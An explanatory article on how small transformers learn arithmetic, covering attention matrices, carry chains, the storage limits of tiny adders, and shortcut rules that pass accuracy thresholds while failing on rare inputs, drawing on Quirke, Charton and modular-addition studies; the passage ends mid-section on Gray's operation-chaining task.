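# Memorisation shortcuts in small arithmetic transformers: how they pass training checks and what attention matrices reveal

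## How a small transformer adds numbers, and what its attention matrix shows

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. The large language models behind chatbots are transformers with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Researchers also train tiny transformers, with anywhere from under a hundred to about ten million parameters, only on arithmetic. Arithmetic is useful because every sum has one right answer and at least one known procedure for reaching it, so researchers can check the network's answers and also investigate whether it reached them by a procedure that works on every sum. A network can get 99% of new sums right with a procedure that is bound to fail on the rest, and much of the research on these small models is about detecting when that has happened.

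### From a sum to a row of tokens

A transformer works on symbols called tokens, and arithmetic models usually get one token per character. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a single-layer model to add five-digit numbers. Each problem is a row of tokens, so 54321+77779=132100 is a row of 18. The answer always has six digits, with a leading zero if necessary, so each column of the sum is at the same place in every row. The network converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector for the token's place. Without the second vector, it would have no direct record of whether a row contained 45 or 54.

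*About the Addition Competition* is the rules page for the investment firm Paradigm's contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. It describes how a model produces an answer. A program gives the network the problem up to and including the equals sign. The network scores every token in its vocabulary, the program appends the top-scoring token to the input, and the network runs again on the longer input until the answer is complete. Engineers call such a model autoregressive because its earlier output becomes part of its later input, and nothing else passes from one step to the next.

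Quirke and Barez use 445 + 555 = 1000 as an example of a hard case. The network receives 4 4 5 + 5 5 5 = and has to output 1 0 0 0.

### Highest digit first or lowest digit first

In the ordinary order, the answer to 555 + 445 is written as 1000, starting with the 1. A person adding on paper would find that digit last, because it depends on a carry that starts in the units column. If 445 is replaced by 444, the answer becomes 0999 and every digit changes. A model that writes the highest digit first must therefore have resolved every carry by the time it processes the equals sign. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) state as a lemma that any procedure that outputs a sum from the top digit down needs access to all the digits of both numbers from its first step.

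Reverse the answer, so that the model writes 0 0 0 1, and each step becomes local. By a second lemma in the same paper, each digit now depends on three things only: the two digits in its own column and the carry from the column before. The carry never appears in the row, but the model can work it out. As Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, point out, a correct answer digit together with the two digits above it fixes the carry that leaves the column. In 445 + 555 the tens digits are 4 and 5, which make 9. If the model has just written a 0 there, a carry must have come in and another must go out. If it has correctly written a 9, there was no carry in either direction. (Kim and No study masked diffusion models, which can fill in answer digits in any order, but this piece of arithmetic holds for any model that writes the lowest digit first.)

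Lee and colleagues trained a six-layer model of about 10.6 million parameters on three-digit sums in each digit order. It got 87.18% of test sums right in the ordinary order and 99.97% in the reversed order. Some of that gap may come from formatting, because the reversed examples also had a marker at each end in place of zero-padding, and padding had helped in both orders.

The lemmas also don't predict what a model learns first. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on sums of four numbers below 1,000, and the models learned faster when the answer was written in the ordinary order. In either order, they learned the highest digit first and then the lower ones in turn. The researchers attribute this to correlations between digits. The leading digit of a sum correlates with the leading digits of the numbers being added, but a lower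 digit doesn't correlate with any single input digit unless the carry out of its column is also known.

Highest-first addition is hard for small transformers, but they can learn it. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small models, most with two or three layers, to write the highest digit first, and added problems with long carries to the training data. Of the models, 29 missed fewer than ten questions in a million.

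### What one attention head computes

For any of this to work, information about the digits has to travel. At the equals sign, the network's starting vector encodes an equals sign and its place in the row, and nothing about 4s or 5s. Attention heads do the moving. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the formula for its heads. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. The head first computes three new vectors at every position:

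$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The three $W$s are matrices of parameters, which training adjusts. The query $q_i$ encodes what sort of token position $i$ should draw on. The key $k_i$ encodes what sort of token position $i$ is, for the purposes of that match, and the value $v_i$ is the content that moves if the match succeeds. The head then computes a weight for each pair of positions, a reading position $i$ and a source position $j$:

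$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when query and key match. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, stops the scores from growing with that number. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make training harder. The exponentials and the division by their sum make up the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The index $l$ in the denominator runs over all the positions that share the weight. The zeros for $j > i$ are the causal mask, which stops a position from using tokens to its right. During training, those tokens would include the answer it has to predict.

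Finally the head takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

Another matrix of parameters converts $r_i$ to the same length as the vector at position $i$, and the network adds the result to that vector. The weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention matrix.

A toy row of three tokens, 4, 5 and =, shows the arithmetic. Let $d_k$ be 4. Suppose that both digits have the key (1, 1, 0, 0), that the equals sign has the key (0, 0, 1, 0), and that the equals sign's query is (2, 2, 0, 0). The query's dot product with each digit's key is 4, and with the equals sign's own key it is 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 7.39 and 1, which total 15.78, so the weights come to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The whole matrix looks like this:

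| Reading position | weight on 4 | weight on 5 | weight on = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| = | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

The first token can attend only to itself. The second splits its weight evenly, because the two digits have the same key and so get the same score from any query. The bottom row is the one that matters for addition, since the model predicts its first answer digit at the equals sign. Suppose the values are single numbers, with 4 for the 4, 5 for the 5 and 0 for the equals sign. Then the head delivers 0.468 × 4 + 0.468 × 5, or about 4.21, to the last position. Because the head weights the two digits equally, this output is their sum multiplied by a constant, 0.468 × 9, and the digits 3 and 6 would produce the same number.

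In a real matrix, the row for a given digit is the one at the position where the model is about to write that digit. Its entries show what share of the head's input comes from each earlier token, but not what that input contains. If both values in the toy example had been 0, the row would have been the same, but the head would have moved nothing useful. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress this distinction between where a head reads from and what it takes. They also warn that a head may put no weight on a token because another head already covers it, so the rows of all the heads in a layer need to be read together.

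In Quirke and Barez's one-layer adder, the attention matrix is 18 by 18, with one row and one column per token. From the equals sign's row downwards, each of three heads attends to one pair of digits per row, moving from the highest place value to the lowest. This forms two descending staircases in the matrix, one for each number being added. The heads are offset from one another by one step, so together they cover three neighbouring place values in each row. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) includes a matrix from a model that writes four-digit sums lowest digit first. That model attends mainly to the digits relevant to the current step and, less strongly, to the preceding ones.

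The feed-forward layer comes after attention and applies the same function to each position separately. It can use the 4.21 at the equals sign to raise the score of the token 9, but it cannot read a digit from another position, because only attention heads move information between positions. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of Lee's who set up another contest for the smallest adding transformer in 2026, says that attention lines up the digits, the feed-forward layer does the arithmetic for each column, and writing the answer step by step passes the carry along.

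The attention matrix is useful evidence because attention is the only way a transformer moves information between positions. If a one-layer model writes a digit at a position where no head puts any weight on the units column, the units digits cannot directly affect that digit, though answer digits already written may carry some information about them. The inference is weaker for a model with more layers, because a first-layer head can copy the units digits to an intermediate position and a second-layer head can retrieve them from there.

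### Which columns pass a carry along

How far to the right a model must check for carries depends on the digits. If the two digits in a column add up to 10 or more before any incoming carry, the column always sends a carry to the left. If they add up to 8 or less, it never does, because an incoming carry would raise the total to 9 at most. If they add up to exactly 9, the column sends a carry only if it receives one. Kim and No call these three cases "generate", "kill" and "propagate", while Quirke, Neo and Barez label them 1, 0 and U, for uncertain. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 always send a carry, 45 never do, and 10 send one only if they receive one.

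Neighbouring columns that each make 9 form a carry chain. The running example has one that is two columns long:

| Column | Digits | Sum | Effect | Carry in | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | none | 0 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 | 9 | passes on what arrives | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 9 | passes on what arrives | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 5 + 5 | 10 | sends a carry | 0 | 0 |

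In 445 + 555, the units produce a carry that passes through the tens and hundreds and becomes the leading 1 of 1000. In 444 + 555, the tens and hundreds digits are the same, but the units produce no carry, so the answer is 0999. For sums like these, a model that writes the highest digit first must therefore use the columns all the way down to the units to decide whether that digit is 1 or 0.

### How trainers check the result

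Any of three common scores can serve as the training check, the figure used to decide whether training has worked. Loss is the quantity that training minimises. For one answer digit it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct digit, so it is about 0.11 if the model gave that digit 90% and about 0.69 if it gave it 50%. Quirke and Barez average this over all the digits of the answer. Per-digit accuracy is the share of answer digits that are right, and exact-match accuracy is the share of problems on which every digit is right. If a model answers 0900 to 445 + 555 instead of 1000, two of its four digits are correct, so it scores 50% on per-digit accuracy and 0% on exact match for that problem.

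The same model can score quite differently on individual tokens and whole answers. In *1-layer-addition-v2*, the developer melephant published figures for a one-layer model that adds four-digit numbers. It got 99.38% of generated tokens right but only 97.46% of whole answers, and whole-answer accuracy fell to 89.45% on problems with carry chains.

Researchers normally measure accuracy on problems held out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by repeating answers it had already seen. Lee and colleagues drew their test pairs at random from those not in the training set. Papailiopoulos requires exact answers on at least 99% of 10,000 held-out random pairs of numbers of up to ten digits. Paradigm uses 10,000 random pairs plus ten chosen to be difficult, such as long carry chains, and requires 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010, so a model can miss all ten difficult problems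 and still pass. Quirke, Neo and Barez are much stricter, allowing fewer than ten errors in a million test questions.

### Intended algorithm, shortcut and memorisation

The intended algorithm is the rule that gives the right answer on every input in the task. For addition, this is column addition with full carrying, or any equivalent method. A model that works from the highest digit down and resolves every carry chain correctly has also learned the intended algorithm.

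A shortcut is a computation that gives the right answer on most tested inputs but differs from the intended algorithm on others. The typical shortcut in addition checks too few columns for a carry. A model's lookahead is the number of lower columns it uses to decide whether a carry arrives. Suppose the model assumes no carry when the digits in each of those columns sum to 9. On 445 + 555, a lookahead of one gives 0900. The tens digit is right because the model checks the units column, which produces a carry. The hundreds and thousands digits are wrong because the one column checked for each sums to 9. A lookahead of two corrects the hundreds digit and gives 0000, and a lookahead of three gives the correct answer, 1000. A lookahead of two still does very well by the usual standard, exact-match accuracy. Among the million ordered pairs of numbers from 000 to 999, it fails on the 4,500 where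 the hundreds and tens columns each sum to 9 and the units column produces a carry, so its accuracy is 99.55%.

Memorisation is storing the answers to particular training problems. A model that has only memorised fails on almost all new problems, whereas a model that uses a shortcut solves new problems of the common kinds but fails on the rare kinds, whether or not the problems are new. Some models memorise first, then abruptly begin to solve held-out problems late in training, which researchers call grokking. The stored answers form a lookup table, which may hold whole problems or only small parts, such as the sums of single pairs of digits. A model can use a table of such parts as one component of a general method.

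A shortcut that reaches the pass mark meets the training objective as written without doing what the developers wanted, which is why some researchers discuss these adders alongside specification gaming. Researchers dispute whether a high score on held-out problems shows that a model has learned the intended algorithm, and whether its attention matrix can show that it has not.

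## The case that success on unseen problems rules out memorisation

A model that has merely stored answers can solve a test problem only if that problem appeared in training. There are 10 billion problems with two five-digit numbers, since each number has 100,000 possible values, and 10^20 with two ten-digit numbers. Training covers a tiny share of either set, so a stored list of answers cannot explain a high score on unseen problems.

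Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, generated new sums at every training step to discourage memorisation. Their main five-digit model trained on 30,000 batches of 64 sums, and the total of 1.92 million is about 0.02% of the possible problems. The model got more than 999,990 random questions in a million right. A model that only stored its training sums would get about 190 right, or roughly 380 if it could also answer each sum with its two numbers swapped.

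Guessing wouldn't close that gap, because *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) puts the number of possible answers to a five-digit sum at 200,000. About 50,000 problems share each answer on average, so a model could in principle store each answer once. But it would still have to do the addition to work out which answer belongs to a given problem.

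Overlap between training and test problems is even less likely for ten-digit sums. If a training run includes a billion different sums, the chance that it includes any of 10,000 random test problems is about one in ten million.

### What 57 parameters can hold

A separate argument concerns storage. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes an entry to AdderBoard, Papailiopoulos's contest for ten-digit adders. The entry has 57 parameters, all learned from random starting values, and it answered all 10,010 test problems correctly.

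In the usual 32-bit format, 57 parameters take up 1,824 bits, or 228 bytes. The sum of two ten-digit numbers can be as large as 19,999,999,998, so storing one answer takes about 34 bits.

| Contents | Bits |
|---|---|
| MicroAdder's 57 parameters | 1,824 |
| Answers to the 10,010 test problems | about 340,000 |
| Answers to every ten-digit sum | about 3.4 × 10^21 |
| Digit and outgoing carry for every case of a single column | about 860 |

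The model has room for about 53 answers, with none left to record which problems they belong to. Even someone who knew the test in advance could not fit all its answers into the model. Zarechnev's total excludes ten values that he fixed before training, but those would add only 320 bits.

However, a complete table for one column would fit. It needs 200 entries (100 pairs of digits, each with and without an incoming carry), and each entry gives one digit and one outgoing carry. So the storage argument rules out memorising whole answers, but not memorising the results for single columns.

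The argument from storage capacity also works only for very small models. The parameters of the 10.6-million-parameter model that Lee and colleagues trained on three-digit sums hold about 340 million bits, while the answers to all million three-digit problems need about 11 million. For a model of that size, the evidence against memorisation has to come from its success on problems kept out of training.

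### The smallest trained and hand-coded adders

AdderBoard ranks trained models separately from hand-coded ones, whose designers worked out the weights themselves. In spring 2026, Papailiopoulos listed the leaders as a trained model with 62 parameters and a hand-coded one with 10, both with perfect scores. MicroAdder has 57 parameters, five fewer than the listed trained model, and Zarechnev described it in March as the smallest known trained model to add ten-digit numbers perfectly.

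The smallest hand-coded adder now has five parameters. Ganesan (2026) reports in *Infinity Machine* that an AI agent designed it in eight minutes for $1.05, and that the adder got all 10,010 problems right. Two attention heads find the digits using a fixed wave-like position code that repeats every 11 tokens, and the carry passes through the answer digits already written. Ganesan gives the previous best as 10 parameters under strict counting, or 6 if a disputed entry is accepted.

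Such disputes are common because designers disagree about what counts as a parameter. AdderBoard counts a value once however often the model reuses it, and ignores fixed wave-like position codes. Paradigm counts frozen weights as well, so totals from the two contests aren't comparable. *TinyAdder* describes a nine-parameter design and concedes that it pushes the rules. alexlitz's *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* counts 36 parameters in a hand-coded adder that has 95 if every non-zero entry counts. These differences matter little for the storage argument, because even 95 double-precision numbers take up only 6,080 bits, enough to store fewer than 180 answers.

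A hand-coded adder proves that a transformer of that size can represent addition, even if training would never find the weights. A trained adder also proves that training can find weights that work. Zarechnev compared his 57-parameter trained model with hand-coded models of 36 to 40 parameters and put the ratio between learned and hand-coded parameter counts at 1.43. Compared with Ganesan's five parameters, the ratio is more than 11, although some of that comes from cleverer designs and more generous counting.

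alexlitz's design shows why training may miss the most compact solutions. Its attention weights fall by a factor of ten from one digit to the next, so a single weighted sum gives the numerical value of the whole problem. The model then picks, at each step, the largest digit that fits into what remains. This needs double precision, because one entry has to hold an 11-digit number accurately, and it produces enormous scores for the output digits. alexlitz doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn it, partly because those scores would almost certainly make training unstable.

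The hand-coded models show that five parameters are enough for real addition, so MicroAdder's count of 57 is no reason to suspect it of using a shortcut. But the designer of a hand-coded model knows what procedure its weights carry out, and nobody has that assurance about trained weights.

### How MicroAdder learned to add

Zarechnev calls MicroAdder a weekend project and credits Anthropic's model Claude as co-author. They began with another contestant's 242-parameter design and cut it down in twelve steps, checking each version on all 10,010 problems.

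The final model has one layer and one attention head, and it writes the lowest digit first. Each token's vector has five entries, two for the digit and three for its place. Three parameters arrange the ten digits along an arc of a circle, and a fixed formula supplies the place entries. The head computes its queries and keys from the place entries alone, so its attention depends only on place, while its values carry the digits. The feed-forward layer has two hidden units. With one, the model got only 60% of tokens right. The last cut, from 67 parameters to 57, came from using the same ten-parameter matrix to produce the head's values, convert the feed-forward layer's output and help score the possible next digits.

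Training starts with short numbers and moves on to longer ones. Zarechnev reports that in a typical run, the model reaches 50–70% token accuracy during the first 20,000 steps but gets almost no whole answers right. Over roughly the next 20,000 steps, exact-match accuracy jumps from zero to above 90%. It then swings between 50% and 100% before settling at 100% after about 80,000 steps. The 57-parameter model was trained for only 60,000 steps, and its accuracy jumped at step 44,000.

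Zarechnev calls the early stage memorisation and the jump grokking, but the early scores look more like those of a shortcut. Of the 100 digit pairs, 55 add up to 9 or less, so a model that added every column correctly but ignored carries would get a little over half the digits of a random sum right, and only about one whole answer in 400. The comparison is rough because carry-heavy sums dominated the early training data. Still, a model with room for only 53 answers could hardly have reached those scores by storing them.

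The training data strongly affected whether the jump came at all. In random ten-digit sums, a carry that starts in the units and runs through all nine other columns appears about once in 2.2 billion problems, so ordinary training would almost never include one. In earlier runs, Zarechnev made 30% of the training sums carry-heavy and removed them once the model got 90% of tokens right. About one random seed in ten succeeded (the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights). Raising the share while keeping the removal rule caused a cycle in which accuracy rose, the hard sums disappeared, accuracy fell and the hard sums came back.

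Zarechnev then raised the share to 80% and reduced it on a fixed schedule, regardless of the model's accuracy. All three seeds succeeded. For the 57-parameter model, the share fell steadily from 80% to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000, according to the code Zarechnev publishes under the name evindor. The evidence on seeds is thin because the comparison is between a 75-parameter model and a 74-parameter one, and both the share and the schedule changed. For the 57-parameter model, Zarechnev lists a single successful seed.

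It is also unclear how the trained model handles carries. According to the write-up's introduction, a one-layer model has to look ahead through the input digits to find them. A later passage describes the trained model as passing the carry along through the answer digits it has already written, which is the natural method when the lowest digit comes first. Either method could produce a perfect score, so the score doesn't show which one the model learned.

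### An adder that resolves the carries in advance

The case for real learning is stronger when researchers have also looked inside the model. Quirke and colleagues analysed 44 models trained on addition, subtraction or both. Fifteen of them are two-layer models that only add, with three heads per layer and numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Thirteen of these exceeded 99.999% accuracy. Nine made no mistakes in a million questions, and four made between one and three. Of the other two, the 15-digit model made 10 mistakes and the 14-digit model made 199. A one-layer model for five-digit numbers made 12,621 mistakes in a million questions, and giving it more heads didn't help much. The smallest model that did far better had two layers with three heads each.

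These models write the highest digit first, so they start with the carries. An operation that Quirke and colleagues call TriCase sorts the columns into the three classes described earlier: definite carry, possible carry and no carry. A further operation, TriAdd, resolves the possible carries by consulting the column below. Write $T_n$ for the class of column $n$, counting from zero at the units, and $V_n$ for the resolved result, with $V_0 = T_0$. Then for every higher column:

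$$V_n = \begin{cases} \text{carry} & \text{if } T_n = \text{carry, or if } T_n = \text{possible and } V_{n-1} = \text{carry} \\ \text{no carry} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sum 44444 + 55556 makes this work as hard as it can, because four columns in a row add up to 9:

| Column | Digits | Sum | Class | Resolved | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 + 6 | 10 | carry | carry | 0 |
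| Tens | 4 + 5 | 9 | possible | carry | 0 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 | 9 | possible | carry | 0 |
| Thousands | 4 + 5 | 9 | possible | carry | 0 |
| Ten-thousands | 4 + 5 | 9 | possible | carry | 0 |

The carry out of the ten-thousands column becomes the leading 1 of the answer, 100000. The model gets every other carry it needs from the same pass. Each remaining digit is the last digit of its column's sum, including any carry from the column to its right.

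Quirke and colleagues traced these steps to particular places in one five-digit model. The model starts working out the carries before it reaches the equals sign. A first-layer head classifies the hundreds column at the token for the second number's hundreds digit, and the tens column at the next token. The model combines the tens with the units at the units digit, then brings in the two highest columns at the equals sign and writes the first digit of the answer.

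They tested this account by interfering with the model. When they replaced the output of the head at the units digit with its average, the model did worse on the four highest answer digits but not on the two lowest. The account predicts this, because the head supplies the carry out of the tens column. The outputs of several heads also fell into three clusters that matched the three classes. Copying a head's output from one question into another gave results consistent with the account at every place they tried.

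They had already abandoned two other explanations, including one in which the model stores each column's total as a number from 0 to 18. Some details are still unresolved, such as whether certain heads distinguish all three classes or only two.

This is much better evidence than a test score, because it identifies a procedure that would give the right answer on every input if the model carried it out perfectly. An automated search then found the parts of the same procedure in all fifteen two-layer models. One of these is the 14-digit model, which fails 199 times in a million, so a model can have all the parts and still get some sums wrong.

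### Errors that random tests rarely find

The counting and storage arguments rule out a table of whole problems, but not a general rule that fails on rare inputs. Such a rule also works on sums that were not in the training data, and it may take no more space than a correct one.

Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, considered a rule of this kind that uses only three neighbouring columns. Liu expected it to score 99.5%, enough to pass AdderBoard's 99% threshold, while failing on longer carries. That estimate is closer to the rule's accuracy on single digits than on whole answers. On random ten-digit sums, a rule that checks two lower columns for carries would get about 96.4% of whole answers right. Checking a third lower column would raise this to about 99.7%, enough to pass.

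Even much stricter tests can miss errors that are much rarer. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) asked how many examples a tester needs to be certain that a model has no errors. They proved that adding one attention head and six entries per vector is enough to change a transformer's output on one small block of inputs and nowhere else. The number of possible blocks grows exponentially with input length, and each test example checks only one block, so a tester needs an example from every block to rule out every altered model.

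That is a worst case, and ordinary training need not produce such models. So Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct, with 150 models each for 8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit numbers. Every model first had to make no errors on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers from the training data and up to 20,000 from a validation set. They then tested the models on pairs kept out of both. One of the 8-bit models still made mistakes, as did 10 of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models.

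The faulty models made very few mistakes, and mostly different ones. At 10 bits, the median was five errors in a pool of about 3.1 million test examples, and no two of the ten models failed on the same example. Ten well-chosen examples would therefore have exposed all ten. A tester sampling at random would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the pool, for a 95% chance of catching them all.

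## The case that models which pass often rely on shortcuts

The faulty models in Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's experiment failed on a few inputs out of millions. Other trained models score well but fail on whole classes of problems. For some of these models, researchers can state the rule the model follows instead of the intended one.

### Answering a sum from its mirror image

The argument that stored answers cannot solve new problems is weakest when there are few problems. In modular addition, a model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus p. With p = 113, the answer to 100 + 50 is 37. There are only p² problems, here 12,769, so researchers usually train a model on a random share of them and test it on the rest. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses this modulus with a training share of 60%, and states the common view that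 a memorising solution "has no particular reason to succeed on withheld pairs".

But a + b and b + a have the same answer, so a model that ignores the order of the numbers can answer 50 + 100 if it has stored 100 + 50. Suppose the training set holds N of the p² problems, drawn at random, and take any held-out problem. The chance that its two numbers differ, so that it has a distinct mirror image, is (p − 1)/p. The chance that the mirror image is in the training set is N/(p² − 1), because the training problems are a random draw from the other p² − 1. With f for the training share N/p², a table that ignores order therefore answers, on average, this share of the held-out problems:

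$$\frac{p-1}{p}\cdot\frac{N}{p^2-1} \;=\; \frac{N}{p(p+1)} \;=\; f\cdot\frac{p}{p+1}$$

For p = 113 the last factor is 0.991, so the share is almost exactly f. A training share of 60% gives 59.5%, and lucky guesses on the remaining problems add about 0.4 percentage points.

Other recent experiments also let a model answer some test pairs by memorising the same numbers in the opposite order. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a split meant to prevent the memorisation of pairs. It shuffles all 9,409 ordered pairs for p = 97 and trains on half, so a lookup table of the training pairs that ignored order would answer about 2,330 of the 4,705 test pairs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 20% of the same pairs. Its networks that aren't transformers first add the two numbers' vectors together, so they receive the same input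 for a + b and b + a. Such a network would get about 20% of the test right if it had only memorised its training pairs, compared with 1% for blind guessing.

Mirror images may also explain part of an early result. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found in *Grokking*, the paper that first described the phenomenon, that operations that give the same answer in either order tend to need less training data than similar operations that don't. They suggest that a transformer can easily learn to ignore position. If it does, a model trained on half of all ordered pairs has seen 75% of the sums in at least one order.

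Whether transformers take this shortcut is less clear. In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113 and checked whether it gave the same answer to a + b and b + a. It did so reliably only once it began to solve held-out problems in general, so it seems to have stored each order separately at first. When they added random noise to the input vectors during training, the model treated the two orders alike as soon as it had fitted the training set, and its test accuracy then rose in steps. A stage in which the model could solve only the held-out problems whose reversed pair was in the training set would produce a step at around 30%, although Tan and Huang attribute the steps to memorising first and generalising later.

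A few researchers have kept n + m and m + n from being split between training and test data. *Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks* (2019) reports on networks that take sums as pictures, with n + m and m + n always withheld together. With numbers up to 29, the networks had to train on 86% of the pictures to get over 90% of the rest right, but 15% was enough when the set had 90,000 pictures. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, kept only one order of each pair for p = 53 and trained simple two-layer networks on half of what remained. Test accuracy peaked at 85%. Some of the shortfall comes from halving the dataset, since accuracy recovered when they trained on 80% of the pairs. Memorisation would have scored about 2% with either split, so these networks had learned something more general, though neither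 this experiment nor the 2019 one used a transformer.

Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) report a more surprising control in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*. They used kernel machines, which predict from weighted similarity to the training examples, and trained them on every pair for p = 61 except the doubles, such as 7 + 7, which stay the same when swapped. Accuracy on the doubles was near zero, even though the training set covered 98% of the table. Removing one random pair from the training set raised accuracy to 98% for one type of kernel, while another type needed about 200 pairs removed. Removing pairs together with their swapped versions made no difference. Tomàs and colleagues conclude that the machine learns whatever symmetry the training set has, so if swapping is enough to account for the set, it learns swapping and not addition.

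Learning that the two numbers can be swapped may still be a step towards learning addition. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, measured how far networks violated commutativity, a + b = b + a, and associativity, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). Runs reached perfect test accuracy once the violations fell below a certain level, and penalising violations during training made this happen earlier. Associativity matters because it relates sums of different numbers, whereas commutativity relates each problem only to its swapped version.

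So the shortcut can produce a test score of at most about the training share. A model that trains on 30% of the table and gets 99% of the rest right has learned more than swapping. But with a training share of 95%, swapping alone would score 94%, and a trainer would be wrong to take that score as a sign of real addition.

### Recognising only the common divisors

The most thoroughly documented shortcut of this kind comes from a different task. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers to find the largest whole number that divides two given numbers, each up to a million. Training used newly generated pairs throughout, and with 10^12 possible pairs, hardly any test problem could have appeared in training. In base 10, the best model got 84.7% of random pairs right, but it could produce only 13 of the 100 divisors from 1 to 100.

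Those 13 divisors are the products, up to 100, of one number from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and one from 1, 5, 25. When the right answer is not among them, the model gives the largest of the 13 that divides both numbers. For example, it gives 5 when the right answer is 15, and 1 when it is 7. This rule accounts for about 99.9% of the model's output, right and wrong.

The number base determines which divisors a model learns. In base 10, the last digit of a number shows whether it is divisible by 2 or 5, and the last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4 or 25, but the last few digits don't show whether it is divisible by 3 or 7. In base 2, the models learned the powers of two, which they could find by counting the zeros at the end of each number. In base 420, which has many small prime factors, the best model learned 38 divisors. In base 997, which is prime, the model answered 1 to almost every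 question.

Even that earns 61%, because two random numbers have greatest common divisor k with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

This comes to 61% for a divisor of 1, 15% for 2 and 7% for 3. Adding up the probabilities for the base-10 model's list gives 84.3%, within half a percentage point of the score Charton measured. The score therefore mostly reflects how often easy cases appear in the test.

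Changing the training data changed the picture a good deal. In the log-uniform version, the training set had as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones, while the test stayed the same:

| Base | Numbers in training | Divisors in training | Accuracy | Divisors right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 997 | uniform | as they fall | 61.3% | 1 |
| 10 | uniform | as they fall | 84.7% | 13 |
| 420 | uniform | as they fall | 96.8% | 38 |
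| 10 | log-uniform | as they fall | 97.6% | 48 |
| 2401 | log-uniform | as they fall | 99.1% | 73 |
| 1000 | log-uniform | as they fall | 99.1% | 71 |
| 1000 | log-uniform | large ones more common | 97.9% | 91 |

The base-2401 model would clear a 99% pass mark, but it gets 27 of the first 100 divisors wrong. These include all 16 primes from 29 to 97, for which it answers 1. By the formula above, only 0.4% of random pairs have one of those primes as their greatest common divisor, so missing them all lowers its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

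The last two rows are the strongest evidence against relying on test accuracy. When Charton also made large divisors more common in training, the number of divisors the base-1000 model got right rose from 71 to 91, but its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 97.9%. A trainer choosing between the two models by accuracy would therefore keep the one that gets fewer divisors right.

But making all divisors equally common destabilised accuracy. A base-10 model's accuracy dropped from 81% to 6% and then 4% in successive rounds of training, while the number of divisors it got right stayed at around 14. The model still sorted pairs into the same groups, but because no answer was more common than the others within a group, its answer for each group changed from round to round. Accuracy jumped whenever its answer for the largest group was 1.

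Charton views these models more favourably than the word "shortcut" suggests. During training, they learn divisibility by one new prime or prime power at a time, much as a sieve would, and Charton expects that they would eventually learn every divisor. On that view, the base-10 model has an incomplete version of a correct method. That seems a fair description of where training was heading, but it doesn't help anyone using the unfinished model. A larger network didn't complete the method either. In base 30, a model with 714 million parameters scored 93.4%, against 93.3% for one with fewer than 300,000.

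### Fitting the combinations in the training data

Charton's models saw every divisor in training, if rarely. Models can also fail on combinations that training leaves out. Gray (2026) tested this in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, using chains of two operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63. The seven operations all act on the numbers' binary digits. For instance, XOR gives a 1 wherever the two numbers' digits differ, and OR gives a 1 wherever at least one of the digits is 1.

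The model has to work out which two operations are in use. Given 5, 3, 18 and 22, it must find one operation that combines 5 and 3, and a second that combines the result with 18 to give 22. Only XOR followed by OR fits, since 5 XOR 3 is 6 and 6 OR 18 is 22. The model then applies the second operation to 6 and a fifth number. If the fifth number is 9, the answer is 6 OR 9, or 15. The model writes out both steps and names the operations.

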